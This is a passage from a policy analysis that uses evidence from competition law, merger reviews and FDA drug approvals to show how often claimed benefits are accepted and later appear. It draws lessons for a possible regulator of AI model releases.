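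Several facts support this second explanation. According to Brook's 2016 article, firms argued for the exemption in 60% of proceedings before the reform but only 22% afterwards, as one would expect if most of the later defendants were running cartels and had no plausible benefits to claim. In most of the cases where firms did argue for it, the Commission found no relevant benefit and never had to consider fair share or indispensability. The Commission also told the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2012 that if an agreement qualified for the exemption, it would "simply not bring a case", or would close one it had already opened.

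Gerard (2012), in *Effects-based enforcement of Article 101 TFEU*, found a similar pattern even after excluding the worst cartels. Of the 18 other decisions in which the Commission found an infringement between 2000 and the end of 2010, 17 treated the agreement as harmful by nature. But Gerard also gives a reason not to dismiss the first explanation. In some of these cases the Commission applied that label and then examined the agreement's actual effects in detail, which suggests that the harm was not so obvious. In several it held that such agreements were "in principle" not eligible for exemption, although the courts have always held that any agreement may qualify.

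The choice of cases probably accounts for most of the fall, since even a lenient authority would have rejected nearly all of these cartels. The test may well have become stricter too, but 45 mostly bad cases can't show by how much. We could tell only if the Commission had also ruled on some agreements with serious benefits. EU law allows it to issue a formal decision that an agreement is lawful, but by 2016 it had never issued one.

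This silence harms honest firms. Before 2004, a company could look at past exemptions to see what kind of evidence had worked. A company assessing itself now has many examples of failure but no recent formal success to copy. Brook worries that some firms will give up useful agreements as a result. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by publishing its reasons for approvals as well as refusals, even when nobody disputes the approval.

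### National authorities and later cases

National competition authorities have also applied the exemption since 2004. They can interpret it differently in some respects because the Commission's guidelines bind only the Commission, as Brook explains in her book's *Introduction and Methodology*. Her chapter *Article 101(3) TFEU* (2022) reports that authorities and courts varied widely in how often they considered and accepted the exemption.

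In the 2004–2017 data from France, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, firms seldom tried to justify an agreement by public benefits such as jobs or the environment, and the authorities seldom accepted those arguments. Brook believes these benefits still influenced outcomes earlier, when officials decided which cases to pursue. In 2016 the Dutch authority announced that it would not act against sustainability agreements with broad social support if everyone involved, including government and citizens' representatives, was positive about them. It had earlier rejected a sustainability agreement called the Chicken of Tomorrow, and Brook found no later investigation of a similar one. In Hungary, a law let the agriculture minister block fines for certain farming cartels. The competition authority could still investigate them, but it closed its open cases in the sector and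 started no new ones.

These agreements escaped the ban without meeting the four conditions, and often without any published reasons. Brook argues that the authorities have strong incentives to work this way, because a case that weighs benefits against harms takes longer, may end without a fine and is more likely to be overturned in court. An AI regulator that can choose which releases to investigate would have the same incentives. Its published decisions might look strict while most risky releases went ahead unexamined.

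Some later acceptances have been informal. In April 2020 the Commission revived the comfort letter for medicine makers that wanted to coordinate hospital supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2022 the Dutch authority told Shell and TotalEnergies that they could jointly offer carbon dioxide storage in empty gas fields under the North Sea. The companies argued that they needed to sell the first part of the capacity together to start the project, and the authority accepted that the benefits made up for the restriction. A well-designed project can therefore pass without appearing in a count of formal decisions.

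### Two sets of officials at the same agency

The best evidence on how officials treat individual claims comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that review mergers. In *Merger Efficiencies at the Federal Trade Commission 1997–2007*, Coate and Heimert (2009) studied internal memos on 186 mergers the agency had investigated in depth. For each merger, the agency's competition staff wrote a memo recommending what to do, and its economists usually wrote their own. Research assistants worked in pairs to record each claimed efficiency and how the staff had treated it.

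| | Competition staff | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Claims discussed | 342 | 311 |
| Accepted | 29 (8%) | 84 (27%) |
| Rejected | 109 (32%) | 37 (12%) |
| No decision | 204 (60%) | 190 (61%) |
| Accepted, as a share of claims decided | 21% | 69% |

Both groups left most claims undecided. Coate and Heimert think this was probably because the claims were complex. Staff also had less reason to examine savings closely in some cases. The FTC settled 121 of the 186 mergers, sometimes on terms that removed the competition problem and let the firms keep most of their savings. It dropped another 48 without taking action, and staff were under less pressure to evaluate every effect of those mergers.

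The undecided claims make a single acceptance rate almost meaningless. The competition staff accepted 8% of all the claims they discussed, but 21% of those they decided. The economists accepted 27% of the claims they discussed and 69% of those they decided, so they could be called sceptical or generous depending on the denominator.

The difference between the competition staff and the economists is more informative, because they worked at the same agency under the same guidelines. They didn't always discuss the same claims, but Coate and Heimert also matched the claims one by one. The competition staff said 187 times that a claim was hard to verify. The economists assessed the same claim in 100 of those cases. They raised the same objection in 43 of the 100 and accepted the claim in 25. Of the 84 claims that the economists accepted, the competition staff accepted 19, rejected ten, raised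 concerns about 29 without deciding, and did not object to the other 26.

Coate and Heimert suggest that the economists asked whether a saving was plausible, while the competition staff asked whether the evidence would hold up in court. If so, much of the gap comes from the standard of proof each group had in mind. This is a reason for an AI regulator to have two teams assess some applications separately. If one team accepts three times as many benefits as the other from the same files, the legislators' standard is too vague.

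Both the competition staff and the economists objected most often that claimed benefits could not be verified, and next most often that they were not specific to the merger. The competition staff raised the first objection for 60% of the claims they did not accept and the second for nearly half. Firms usually met other objections before anyone asked whether the benefits would be passed on to customers. Doubts about pass-on were much less common, raised for 22% of the claims the competition staff did not accept and 13% of those the economists did not accept.

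Claims too general to classify did worst. The competition staff rejected 12 of 23, and the economists accepted none of the 11 they discussed. Both groups were relatively receptive to what Coate and Heimert call dynamic efficiencies, such as new products or a stronger ability to compete. This is surprising because these benefits are usually harder to measure than the savings from closing a factory. The economists accepted 21 of 49 such claims, or 43%, compared with 24% of other claims. The numbers are small, but they don't suggest that officials refuse to consider arguments about innovation.

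The memos advised the agency's commissioners and were not final decisions. They rarely recorded how much of each claimed saving the staff believed, so a $100 million claim counts the same as a $1 million claim.

### Merger decisions in Brussels and Washington

At the level of whole mergers, efficiencies have a much worse record. The European Commission has never cleared a merger solely because efficiencies outweighed the harm. This doesn't mean it always disbelieves them. When it blocked the parcel company UPS from buying its rival TNT Express in 2013, it accepted some savings from combining their air networks, but found them too small to protect customers in 15 countries. (The EU courts later annulled the decision because the Commission had not shown UPS the final version of its economic model.)

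The Commission came closer to a clearance based on efficiencies later that year, when it approved the oil company Nynas's purchase of a Hamburg refinery from Shell. The Commission expected the merger to lower Nynas's costs and customers to benefit as a result. But it also found that Shell would probably have closed the refinery without the sale, so the merger preserved production that customers would have lost. The approval therefore doesn't show whether the savings alone would have been enough.

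The efficiency defence never comes up in most notified mergers, because the Commission finds no serious harm and clears them quickly. When it does find harm, the firms usually offer to sell part of the business. The defence decides the case only if the harm is serious, no remedy works and the firms still want to merge. The savings would have to be largest in these cases to outweigh the harm.

American courts see an even narrower selection, since only eight of Coate and Heimert's 186 mergers led to a court fight over an injunction. In one of the best-known cases from that period, Heinz wanted to buy Beech-Nut in 2000, which would have left Heinz and the market leader, Gerber, as the only large producers of baby food. Heinz planned to move Beech-Nut's production to its own underused factory and expected the cost of processing Beech-Nut's food to fall by 43%. A trial judge was persuaded, but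 in 2001 the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that had decided *Baker Hughes*, reversed the ruling. It held that a merger in such a concentrated market required "extraordinary" efficiencies.

The court also objected that processing was only part of the cost of a jar. If processing makes up a quarter of a jar's variable cost, a 43% saving on processing reduces the variable cost by about 11%. If Beech-Nut makes half of the merged firm's jars, the average saving across all of them is about 5%. AI developers could easily make similar claims about a model that halves the time needed for one step in vaccine design, though it may shorten the whole process by only a few weeks.

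In 2017 the same court stopped the health insurer Anthem from buying Cigna. Anthem claimed about $2.4 billion a year in savings, mainly because Cigna's customers would pay hospitals and doctors the lower rates that Anthem had negotiated. Two of the three judges doubted that Anthem had verified the savings or needed the merger to achieve them. The third, Brett Kavanaugh, thought that the evidence for large savings was overwhelming and that employers would get most of the money. The judges had the same record but disagreed on nearly every important point, much as the FTC's two groups of staff did.

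Efficiencies can still help a merger survive a court challenge when combined with other factors. In 2020 a federal judge in New York let T-Mobile buy Sprint after finding that the expected network improvements weakened the case against the deal. The judge also relied on Sprint's poor prospects and on a plan to create a new competitor, so again the benefits were not tested on their own.

### Why Australia says yes so often

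Australia has kept the kind of system that the EU gave up in 2004. Firms that want to do something competition law may forbid can first ask the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) for authorisation. The ACCC can grant it if the likely public benefit outweighs the likely public harm. Public benefit has a broad meaning in Australian law, "anything of value to the community generally", so the test is closer to Canada's old defence than to the EU's four conditions. The applicant still has to satisfy the ACCC that the benefits are likely.

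The ACCC grants most of the applications it decides. Many come from small businesses, such as farmers who want to negotiate jointly with a large processor, and the possible harm is often slight. In March 2020 it took only days to give supermarkets temporary permission to coordinate supplies during the pandemic. But in 2017 it rejected a request from several banks to bargain jointly with Apple over access to the iPhone's payment technology and to refuse Apple Pay in the meantime.

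The procedure itself raises the acceptance rate. The ACCC publishes a draft decision and lets other firms and the public comment before it decides. An applicant who sees an unfavourable draft can improve the proposal, accept conditions or withdraw. The ACCC normally has six months to decide an application that doesn't involve a merger, and if it misses the deadline, the law treats the application as granted. Automatic approval would be a poor rule for publishing the weights of a dangerous model, though it may be tolerable when the worst outcome is a few years of higher prices.

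### When applicants choose themselves

Acceptance rates also depend on who chooses to apply, so a regulator can change its rate without changing its standard, for example by changing the cost of an application. Suppose approval is worth €2 million to a developer and an application costs €1 million. Applying is then worthwhile only for developers with at least a 50% chance of approval. Suppose also that 100 developers fall into four equal groups, with approval chances of 5%, 30%, 60% and 90%. If applications were free, all 100 would apply and about 46% would succeed. At €1 million each, only the top two groups apply, and 75% of them succeed.

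The regulator then tightens the standard, and the four groups' chances of approval fall to 0%, 10%, 30% and 80%. Only the top group still applies, so the acceptance rate rises to 80%, although approvals fall from about 38 to 20. Critics could cite the higher rate as evidence that the regulator had become too soft.

Australia's high acceptance rate is therefore compatible with a demanding test, and the European rate of zero is compatible with a reasonable one. Acceptance rates are more useful when the pool of cases is the same, as when two teams assess one set of files. An AI regulator should at least publish how many developers asked for advice, withdrew or changed their plans before a decision. It could also investigate a random sample of releases whose developers never applied, a group that neither the European nor the Australian figures cover.

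## How often claimed benefits appeared

Acceptance rates don't show how many of the claimed benefits later appeared. Measuring that requires a record of the firm's claim, preferably with a number and a date. It also requires a measurement of the outcome and a counterfactual, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the merger or release.

Leaving out the counterfactual can make a claim look far more successful than it was. Suppose a developer claims that its model will cut the time needed to design a vaccine from 20 weeks to 10. A year after the release, laboratories that use the model take 14 weeks. They have saved six of the promised ten weeks, an apparent realization rate of 60%. But similar laboratories without the model have also improved, from 20 weeks to 16, because equipment got better everywhere. The model accounts for only two of the six weeks saved, so the realization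 rate is 20%.

Few studies have all three pieces. Merging firms usually keep their detailed claims confidential, so most researchers compare the costs or prices of firms that merged with those of firms that didn't. These comparisons can show that mergers bring some benefit, but not whether it is the one the firms promised.

### Hospitals

Hospitals that want to merge often say that a larger group will pay less for supplies. In *Mergers and Marginal Costs*, Craig, Grennan and Swanson (2020) tested this claim with purchase records from 2009 to 2015, comparing what merging and non-merging American hospitals paid for 37 important kinds of supplies. The average acquirer saved nothing, but the average acquired hospital saved 1.9%, or about $214,000 a year, mostly because it got lower prices for implants and similar expensive devices.

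The study has an outcome and a comparison group but no record of what the hospitals claimed, so the economists constructed a hypothetical claim. Hospitals often pay different prices for the same product. Two merging hospitals could argue that they would pay the lower of their two prices on every item, which would save them about 7%. For a merger of equals, Craig and colleagues estimate an actual saving of about 0.5% across both hospitals, or 7% of the hypothetical saving.

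In an earlier draft, Craig, Grennan and Swanson (2018) counted only the acquired hospitals and put their saving at 1.5%. They estimated that this was 10% of what a merger justification might claim, with a plausible range of about 3% to 19%. Dividing the later figure of 1.9% by the 7% benchmark gives about 26%. The same research can therefore support a realization rate of 7%, 10% or 26%. None of these rates is based on a claim that a hospital is on record as making.

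Savings on total costs look larger. Schmitt (2017), in *Do hospital mergers reduce costs?*, compared hospitals acquired between 2000 and 2010 with hospitals whose owners stayed the same, and found that costs at the acquired hospitals fell by 4% to 7%. The two results can both be right, because supplies make up only about 23% of a hospital's operating costs. Saving 1.9% on all supplies would lower the total by only 0.4%, so most of the saving Schmitt found would have to come from elsewhere, such as staff and administration. He had no record of the hospitals' claims either.

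According to UCLA Anderson Review, Schmitt found little if any saving when the merging hospitals shared a market. Those mergers are the most likely to harm competition, so his average overstates the savings in the cases where an authority most needs a benefit to weigh against the harm. Craig and colleagues, however, found that acquired hospitals saved more on implants (5.9%) when the merger was local. Schmitt told HealthLeaders that the average merger reduces costs but that results probably vary widely.

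The American Hospital Association paid for *Hospital Merger Benefits* (Noether and May, 2017). Noether and May interviewed executives from 20 hospital systems, who typically estimated that an acquired hospital saved 5% to 10% of its operating costs. When they compared merged hospitals with similar ones that had not merged, they found a saving of 2.5%. An update by the American Hospital Association (2021), which added 144 acquisitions, found a saving of 3.3% per admission.

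Hospitals achieved between a quarter and two-thirds of the claimed savings, if we treat the executives' estimates as the claim. The comparison is rough because the executives were describing their own mergers and the statistics covered many others. Still, even a study that the industry paid for found much smaller savings than the executives believed they had made.

### A merger with all three pieces of evidence

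*The Anatomy of a Hospital System Merger* (Gaynor, Sacarny and colleagues, 2021) studied a large American hospital chain that bought 49 hospitals from another chain in 2007. The buyer had said it would save tens of millions of dollars through lower overheads, cheaper purchasing and better use of resources, and would complete the changes within two years. The study measured outcomes at the acquired hospitals and the buyer's existing ones for seven years after the merger, and compared them with outcomes at other for-profit hospitals.

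The buyer did much of what it had planned. It sent its own managers to run many of the acquired hospitals, and within five years it had installed its medical records system in 58% of them. But costs per patient at the acquired hospitals did not measurably fall. At the hospitals the buyer already owned, costs per patient rose by 10% compared with other for-profit hospitals, and profit margins fell by about three percentage points. Patients were no more likely to survive. Gaynor and colleagues suggest that the buyer may have diverted money and attention from its old hospitals to its new ones.

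The realization rate was therefore about zero, or negative if the cost increase counts. The study might have missed a small saving. If a chain saves $50 million a year across 100 hospitals, each saves $500,000, which could be too small to distinguish from normal variation in a large hospital's costs. But the 10% increase at the buyer's own hospitals would be much larger than $500,000.

A regulator that had checked only whether the buyer carried out its plan would have recorded a partial success. The same could happen with AI if a developer reported how many hospitals had installed its diagnostic system. Installation is a step towards the benefit, but patients may be no better off.

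Claimed improvements in quality have appeared less often than claimed cost savings. The health economists Mark Pauly and Lawton Robert Burns reviewed the evidence with two colleagues in *Hospital Consolidation and Quality* (2025). They told Penn LDI, a health policy institute, that researchers have found no rigorous evidence that death rates, complications or patient satisfaction improve after a merger. They argue that this is to be expected, because a hospital that can raise its prices has little reason to spend more on quality. They advise regulators to refuse mergers between local rivals, although some states have approved such mergers under official supervision.

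*Hospital M&A Rarely Results in Improved Care Quality* (Asser, 2025) reports on a review of 37 studies, which also found that consolidation seldom improved care or lowered prices. Noether and May found some improvement in quality, but it was too small to distinguish from chance. These findings are averages, and researchers quoted by Harvard Medical School caution that some individual mergers may have helped patients.

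### A railway merger that beat its forecast

The most favourable result comes from the 1996 merger of two American railways, Union Pacific and Southern Pacific. The railways gave their regulator, the Surface Transportation Board, a 400-page operating plan, and they forecast that the merger would save $584 million a year in operating costs after five years. The Board accepted $534 million, mainly because some of the rest was fees from another railway, not real savings. Breen (2004), in *The Union Pacific/Southern Pacific Rail Merger*, found that the company's internal records showed savings of $679 million for 2001, which was 116% of what the railways had claimed and 127% of what the Board had accepted.

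This case has a detailed claim and a measured outcome, but the company measured the outcome itself. Breen, an economist at the FTC, got the records from the company's lawyers and did not know what other records the company might have had. He still thought the figures were plausible. The company used them to run the business, and its managers had little reason to exaggerate their savings because it normally cut their budgets by the amount they had saved.

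The weakest part is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the merger. An economist for the Justice Department, which opposed the merger, had argued that all railways were becoming more productive, so much of the saving on labour would have come anyway. The railways claimed total benefits of $751 million a year, including extra revenue and savings for their customers. He thought the true figure could be as high as $505 million or as low as $73 million. The Board rejected his reasoning on labour, but Breen doubts that the Board checked the railways' own labour figure closely.

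The company's records also left out the costs of the disruption that followed the merger. In 1997, congestion around Houston spread through the railway's network and delayed customers' freight across the western United States for more than a year. The company recorded $439 million in merger savings for 1998, yet its operating costs that year were 95% of its revenue, up from 79% in 1996. The Board had expected the savings to lower this ratio by at least four percentage points, but in 2001 it was still 81%. Breen thinks that storms, a surge in demand and the poor state of Southern Pacific's tracks may have contributed to the delays as much as the merger did.

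Customers probably received some of the savings. From 1996 to 1999, freight rates fell after inflation by 9.2% in the West and 5.1% in the East. Congress's audit office tried to isolate the merger's effect on six kinds of traffic to or from Reno and Salt Lake City. It found that the merger lowered rates for four, raised them for one and left them about the same for the other.

### Power plants

Savings are easier to measure at power plants, because electricity is the same product whoever generates it and US records show how much fuel many plants burn each hour. *Do Mergers and Acquisitions Improve Efficiency?* (Demirer and Karaduman, 2024) uses these records to study 505 deals between 2000 and 2023. On average, acquired plants became 2% more efficient than plants that had not changed hands. The improvement began about five months after the deal and levelled off after 18 months.

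The average combines a 5% rise in efficiency at plants whose direct owner changed with no rise at plants where only the parent company above that owner changed. The new owners do not seem to have spent more on equipment, but 55% of acquired plants had a new manager within a year. The buyers were also typically better at running plants than the sellers. This suggests the gains came from better day-to-day operation, which deals at the parent-company level did little to change.

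The study has no record of what the buyers promised, so it can't show what share of the promised benefits appeared. It also doesn't show whether electricity customers paid less. Demirer and Karaduman mention research on concrete makers that found acquired plants became 6% more productive, but prices still rose.

Power plants may also be unusual. Bruce Blonigen and Justin Pierce studied plants in many industries and found that mergers raised markups on average but had little effect on productivity, according to the summary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*.

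### Cheaper shipping and dearer beer

In 2008 the brewers Miller and Coors combined their American businesses. Miller had six breweries spread around the country, but Coors had only two, so it shipped much of its beer a long way. The firms said they would save on shipping by brewing Coors in Miller's plants. The Justice Department checked this claim and approved the deal without conditions, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How the MillerCoors joint venture changed competition in U.S. brewing*.

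*Efficiencies Brewed* (Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg 2013) separated the effect of the merger's savings from the effect of lost competition by comparing beer prices across 48 regions. The merger shortened shipping distances much more in some regions than in others, and the loss of competition also varied by region. In the average region, the loss of competition raised prices by 1.7%, while shorter shipping distances lowered them by about 2%, so the savings passed on to drinkers roughly offset the increase.

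But the savings reached drinkers later than the price increases did. In the regions where the merger reduced competition most, prices began to rise around the time the firms announced it. Shipping savings did not start to lower prices until a year after approval, and took about another year to reach their full effect.

Miller and Weinberg (2017), in *Understanding the Price Effects of the MillerCoors Joint Venture*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about the same merger. They found that both MillerCoors and its main rival, Anheuser-Busch, raised prices abruptly just after the deal. Prices ended up 6% to 8% higher than they would have been under ordinary competition.

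The studies disagree less than they seem to. A comparison between regions can detect a price change that is larger in Denver than in Boston, but not one that is the same everywhere. If the two remaining large brewers competed less across the whole country, the regional comparison would miss most of the resulting price increase. A merger can therefore pass savings on shipping to customers and still leave them worse off.

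The company's own statements would not have revealed this. MillerCoors told *Beverage Industry* that it was on target to save $50 million in its first year, which may well have been true, but that figure described its costs, not its prices.

### Airlines that set fares together

Competing airlines can also cooperate without merging. The US Department of Transportation can give allied airlines antitrust immunity, which lets them set international fares together. The airlines argue that this makes trips cheaper for passengers who connect between partners' flights.

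The argument is sound in theory. Suppose that 1,200 − *P* people will buy a connecting trip at a total fare of *P* dollars, and ignore the airlines' costs. If each airline sets the fare for its own flight, each charges $400, so the trip costs $800 and 400 people travel. Neither airline considers that its high fare reduces the other's sales. If they set the total fare together, the most profitable choice is $600. Passengers then pay 25% less, 600 people travel and the airlines earn more.

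Early studies found savings of about this size. The economist Jan Brueckner estimated in *International Airfares in the Age of Alliances* (2003) that immunity lowered connecting fares by 13% to 21%. He estimated that codesharing, in which one airline sells seats on another's flights, lowered them by 8% to 17%, and that the two together lowered them by 17% to 30%.

William Gillespie and Oliver Richard, economists at the Justice Department, used later data in *Antitrust Immunity and International Airline Alliances* (2012). They found that allied airlines without immunity offered connecting passengers fares about as low as immunized allies did, so immunity did not lower those fares further. It also reduced competition on nonstop routes that both partners flew.

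If Gillespie and Richard are right, the benefit was real but the airlines did not need immunity to provide it. The alliances would have had a high realization rate if it were measured by whether connecting fares had fallen, but they would have failed the indispensability condition. The gains also went to different passengers from those who lost, since cheaper connections do nothing for someone on a nonstop flight.

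### What managers forecast

Some merging firms publish a forecast of their synergies, the extra savings or sales they expect from combining. *Do Merger-Related Operating Synergies Exist?* (2011), by Gennaro Bernile and Scott Bauguess, compared such forecasts with the firms' later accounts. Operating performance tended to improve more when managers had forecast larger gains. This is evidence that the forecasts are informative and not just publicity.

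Good performance after a merger is weaker evidence of a benefit to the public than of a benefit to the firm. Most merging firms publish no forecast, and those that do are probably more confident than the rest. A firm's accounts also improve if it raises prices, so good performance may be partly a sign of harm.

The consulting firm McKinsey had more detailed records from mergers it knew. In *Where mergers go wrong* (2004), Scott Christofferson and colleagues reported that about 60% of mergers came close to their planned cost savings, while in about a quarter, companies had overestimated the savings by at least 25%. Forecasts of extra revenue were much less reliable, and nearly 70% of mergers fell short of them. Managers know what their own factories and offices cost, but extra sales depend on what customers and rivals do.

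AI developers will often be in the weaker position. A developer can more easily predict how much computing time a new model will save than whether doctors will use it and patients will recover sooner.

### Drugs sold before anyone had to prove that they worked

All these studies cover only some of the claims that firms made. There is a nearly complete audit for American drugs. The 1962 effectiveness requirement also applied to drugs that the FDA had allowed onto the market since 1938 on proof of safety alone, so the agency had to find out which of them worked.

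In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review about 4,000 drugs. Panels of experts reviewed about 16,500 claims that companies had made about what their drugs could treat. The panels found that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness, and that only 434 drugs were effective for every use their makers claimed, according to the Supreme Court's summary in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973).

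The FDA then gave companies a chance to provide more evidence before making its own decisions. By 1984 it had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 still undecided. It had found 68% of the products it ruled on effective.

The two figures measure different things. Suppose a company says that a drug treats asthma, hay fever and colds, but the evidence supports only the asthma claim. The drug counts as effective, even though two of its three claims have failed. Similarly, an AI developer that lists ten benefits for a model could be right that the model is useful but wrong about most of those benefits.

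Some of the claims that failed may have been true. Many companies had never run a well-controlled trial because the law had not required one. But doctors had been prescribing these drugs for years, often with confidence, and long use had not produced good evidence. Eighteen years after the review began, the FDA had still not decided on every product, and companies could usually keep selling a drug until the FDA made a final decision. It would have been much easier to ask for the evidence before the drugs went on sale.

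### The range of realization rates

The table compares the main results. For the drugs, the last column gives the share of claims or products that passed, because the review did not measure how much of each benefit appeared.

| Case | Claim | Measured result | Pass-on | Realization rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital supplies (Craig and colleagues) | None on record; benchmark of about 7% | 1.9% saved at acquired hospitals, nothing at acquirers | Not measured | About 7% of the benchmark for both hospitals together |
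| Hospital costs (Schmitt) | None on record | 4–7% saved at acquired hospitals | Not measured | Unknown |
| Hospital costs, industry study (Noether and May) | 5–10%, in executives' estimates | 2.5% saved at acquired hospitals | Revenue per admission fell | 25–50% |
| Hospital chain (Gaynor and colleagues) | Tens of millions of dollars | No measurable saving; costs rose at the buyer's own hospitals | None; prices rose at the buyer's own hospitals | About zero |
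| Railways (Breen) | $584 million a year | $679 million, by the company's count | Rates fell, partly for other reasons | 116% |
| Power plants (Demirer and Karaduman) | None on record | 2% more efficient | Not measured | Unknown |
| Brewing (Ashenfelter and colleagues; Miller and Weinberg) | Lower shipping costs | Shorter distances | Cut prices by about 2%, but prices rose overall | Unknown |
| Airline immunity | Lower connecting fares | 13–21% lower, or no lower than without immunity | Direct, to connecting passengers only | Disputed |
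| Drugs from 1938–1962 | Effective for the stated uses | Evidence for 30% of claims; 68% of decided products effective | Direct, to patients | 30% or 68% |

Where the share of promised savings that was achieved can be calculated, it ranges from about zero for the hospital chain to 116% for the railway. The railway's figure depends on its own records, and the other rates are all well below 100%. The midpoint of the range, 58%, would be a misleading average because it is far from both of these results.

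An average of all the rows would be even less meaningful, because some of the claims are hypothetical and the results mix costs, fares and medical effects. The average would also depend mostly on the hundreds of small hospital deals if every merger counted equally, and mostly on the railway if mergers were weighted by dollars.

The sample also leaves out mergers that never happened. When an authority blocks a merger, nobody can measure whether the promised savings would have appeared, so these results can't show whether the European Commission was right to reject the exemption in all 45 cases after 2004. The railway case is rare in having both a regulator's estimate and a later figure. The Board accepted 92% of the claimed operating savings by value, which was too cautious by the company's figures.

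The amount of evidence a regulator demands can depend heavily on which past success rate it starts from. Suppose it allows a risky AI release only if a claimed benefit is at least 90% likely to be real. If it starts from the 30% of drug claims that passed, the developer needs evidence that is 21 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. That ratio falls to about four if the regulator starts from the 68% of products that passed. The lower figure is the better starting point when a developer claims a specific benefit, because the higher one includes every drug that worked for at least one of its uses.

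## Conditions, monitoring and withdrawal after permission

Since many claimed benefits never appear, a regulator could give permission first and make the applicant prove the benefit later. It could attach conditions, require regular reports, set an expiry date or keep the power to withdraw the permission.

Expiry and withdrawal differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts. A permission that expires after, say, five years ends unless the firm makes its case again, so the burden of proof stays on the firm. A permission without an expiry date continues until the regulator withdraws it, and the regulator usually has to justify doing so, which in practice moves much of the burden to the regulator.

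### A shipping exemption that ran out

Container shipping lines often form consortia, in which they run a joint service and share space on each other's ships. If three lines each have enough ships for one sailing every three weeks, together they can offer one every week. From 1995 an EU block exemption covered many of these agreements, but it never covered price fixing. Its last version applied to consortia with a market share of up to 30%.

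The exemption always had an expiry date, so the European Commission had to review it every few years. In 2020 the Commission extended it to April 2024, after finding that the lines' costs and their customers' prices per container had both fallen by about 30% in recent years. During the pandemic, freight rates and the lines' profits then rose to record levels, and customers complained about delays. In its next review, the Commission found that the exemption covered few consortia, saved them little legal expense and no longer helped smaller lines compete with larger ones. It let the exemption lapse on 25 April 2024.

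The Commission did not have to prove that consortia harmed anyone. The lapse did not ban them, but each line now has to judge whether its own agreement meets the four conditions or fits another block exemption. If someone challenges the agreement, the line has the burden of proof. The lines objected that they would lose legal certainty.

An expiry date doesn't guarantee a thorough review, since the Commission had renewed or replaced this exemption five times before letting it expire. The 30% fall in prices was also weak evidence, because it didn't show what prices would have been without the exemption.

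### Drugs approved on an early sign of benefit

The FDA has offered accelerated approval for serious diseases since 1992. It lets a company rely on a surrogate measure, an early sign that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For a cancer drug, this is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink. Researchers can measure that in months, while finding out whether patients live longer may take years. The company must then run trials to confirm the benefit.

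In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Ian Liu and colleagues followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that only 20 of these uses (43%) helped patients live longer or improved their quality of life. Yet the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval. At least nine uses therefore got regular approval without that evidence, often because a trial showed that the drug delayed the cancer's growth. Companies had withdrawn ten uses, and the remaining seven were still unresolved.

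Liu and colleagues found that the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 years over the decade they studied. Withdrawal can still take much longer if the company resists. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in 2011. In 2019, a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit, but the company contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

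A company that doubts its own drug has little reason to hurry the confirmatory trial. If the drug earns $200 million a year and the company expects the trial to fail, each year of delay is worth $200 million. Patients also become harder to recruit, because few will join a trial in which they may not get a drug their doctor can already prescribe.

Congress addressed both problems in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. By the time of approval, it must set the trial's terms, which may include a completion date, and the company must report on progress about every six months. The law also created a quicker withdrawal procedure, but the FDA still has to start it. In the EU, the nearest equivalent to this type of approval, a conditional marketing authorisation, lasts only a year at a time, and the company has to apply for renewal.

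### Hospital monopolies under state supervision

Withdrawing a drug is slow but works, because doctors can stop prescribing it. A hospital merger is much harder to undo. Some American states nevertheless use certificates of public advantage to permit mergers that federal antitrust law would probably stop, if the hospitals promise benefits and accept supervision. A certificate protects a merger from federal antitrust law only if the state has clearly chosen to replace competition with regulation and actively supervises the hospitals.

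In a staff paper, the FTC (2022) counted ten such certificates, seven of them for mergers between the only two general hospitals in an area. The states usually limited prices, revenue or profits and set terms on quality. The table shows how prices changed compared with those at similar hospitals.

| Hospital | What the state limited | While the certificate was in force | After it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
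| Mission Health, North Carolina | Profit margin and costs | Up at least 20% in early years; 25% on average in a later study | Up at least 38% |
| Benefis, Montana | Revenue | About the same | Up at least 20% |
| Southern Maine Medical Center (MaineHealth) | Profit margin and expenses | No statistically clear rise | Up almost 50% |
| Maine Medical Center (MaineHealth) | Nothing | Up 38% | Up 62% |

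MaineHealth was buying a hospital about 20 miles from its flagship hospital in Portland. Maine regulated the acquired hospital but not the flagship, so MaineHealth could use its new market power in Portland. After the certificate expired in 2015, quality at the acquired hospital also fell on most measures.

North Carolina limited Mission's profit margins. Such a limit does little to hold down prices if costs can rise. With a 5% margin, a hospital that spends $95 on a treatment can charge $100, and one that spends $114 can charge $120. The state limited Mission's costs as well, but the official who oversaw Mission for nearly 20 years still warned that hospitals could evade the rules.

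Supervision also tends not to last. Mission lobbied for the repeal of North Carolina's law, and Benefis pressed Montana's legislature to end its certificate over the state attorney general's objections. Both kept their monopolies after the supervision ended. Benefis's chief executive told the FTC that he had not seen the later price rises, but he also doubted that certificates deal adequately with rising costs.

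### How far to trust the FTC's evidence

The FTC has a stake in this debate. It campaigns against these certificates state by state, and it would have more power over hospital mergers without them. The American Hospital Association (AHA) takes no position on the certificates but partly blames the FTC for their popularity, arguing that fewer hospitals would seek them if the agency accepted efficiency claims more often. In the same consultation, the consulting firm Kaufman Hall said that competition is unlikely to lower costs where hospitals have far more beds than patients need.

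The research is less one-sided than the campaign. In *Certificates of Public Advantage and Hospital Mergers*, Garmon and Bhatt (2022) concluded from four cases that well-designed regulation can hold prices down. They also found that two of the four certificates were badly designed, and that all but one later expired or lost their legal basis after the hospitals lobbied.

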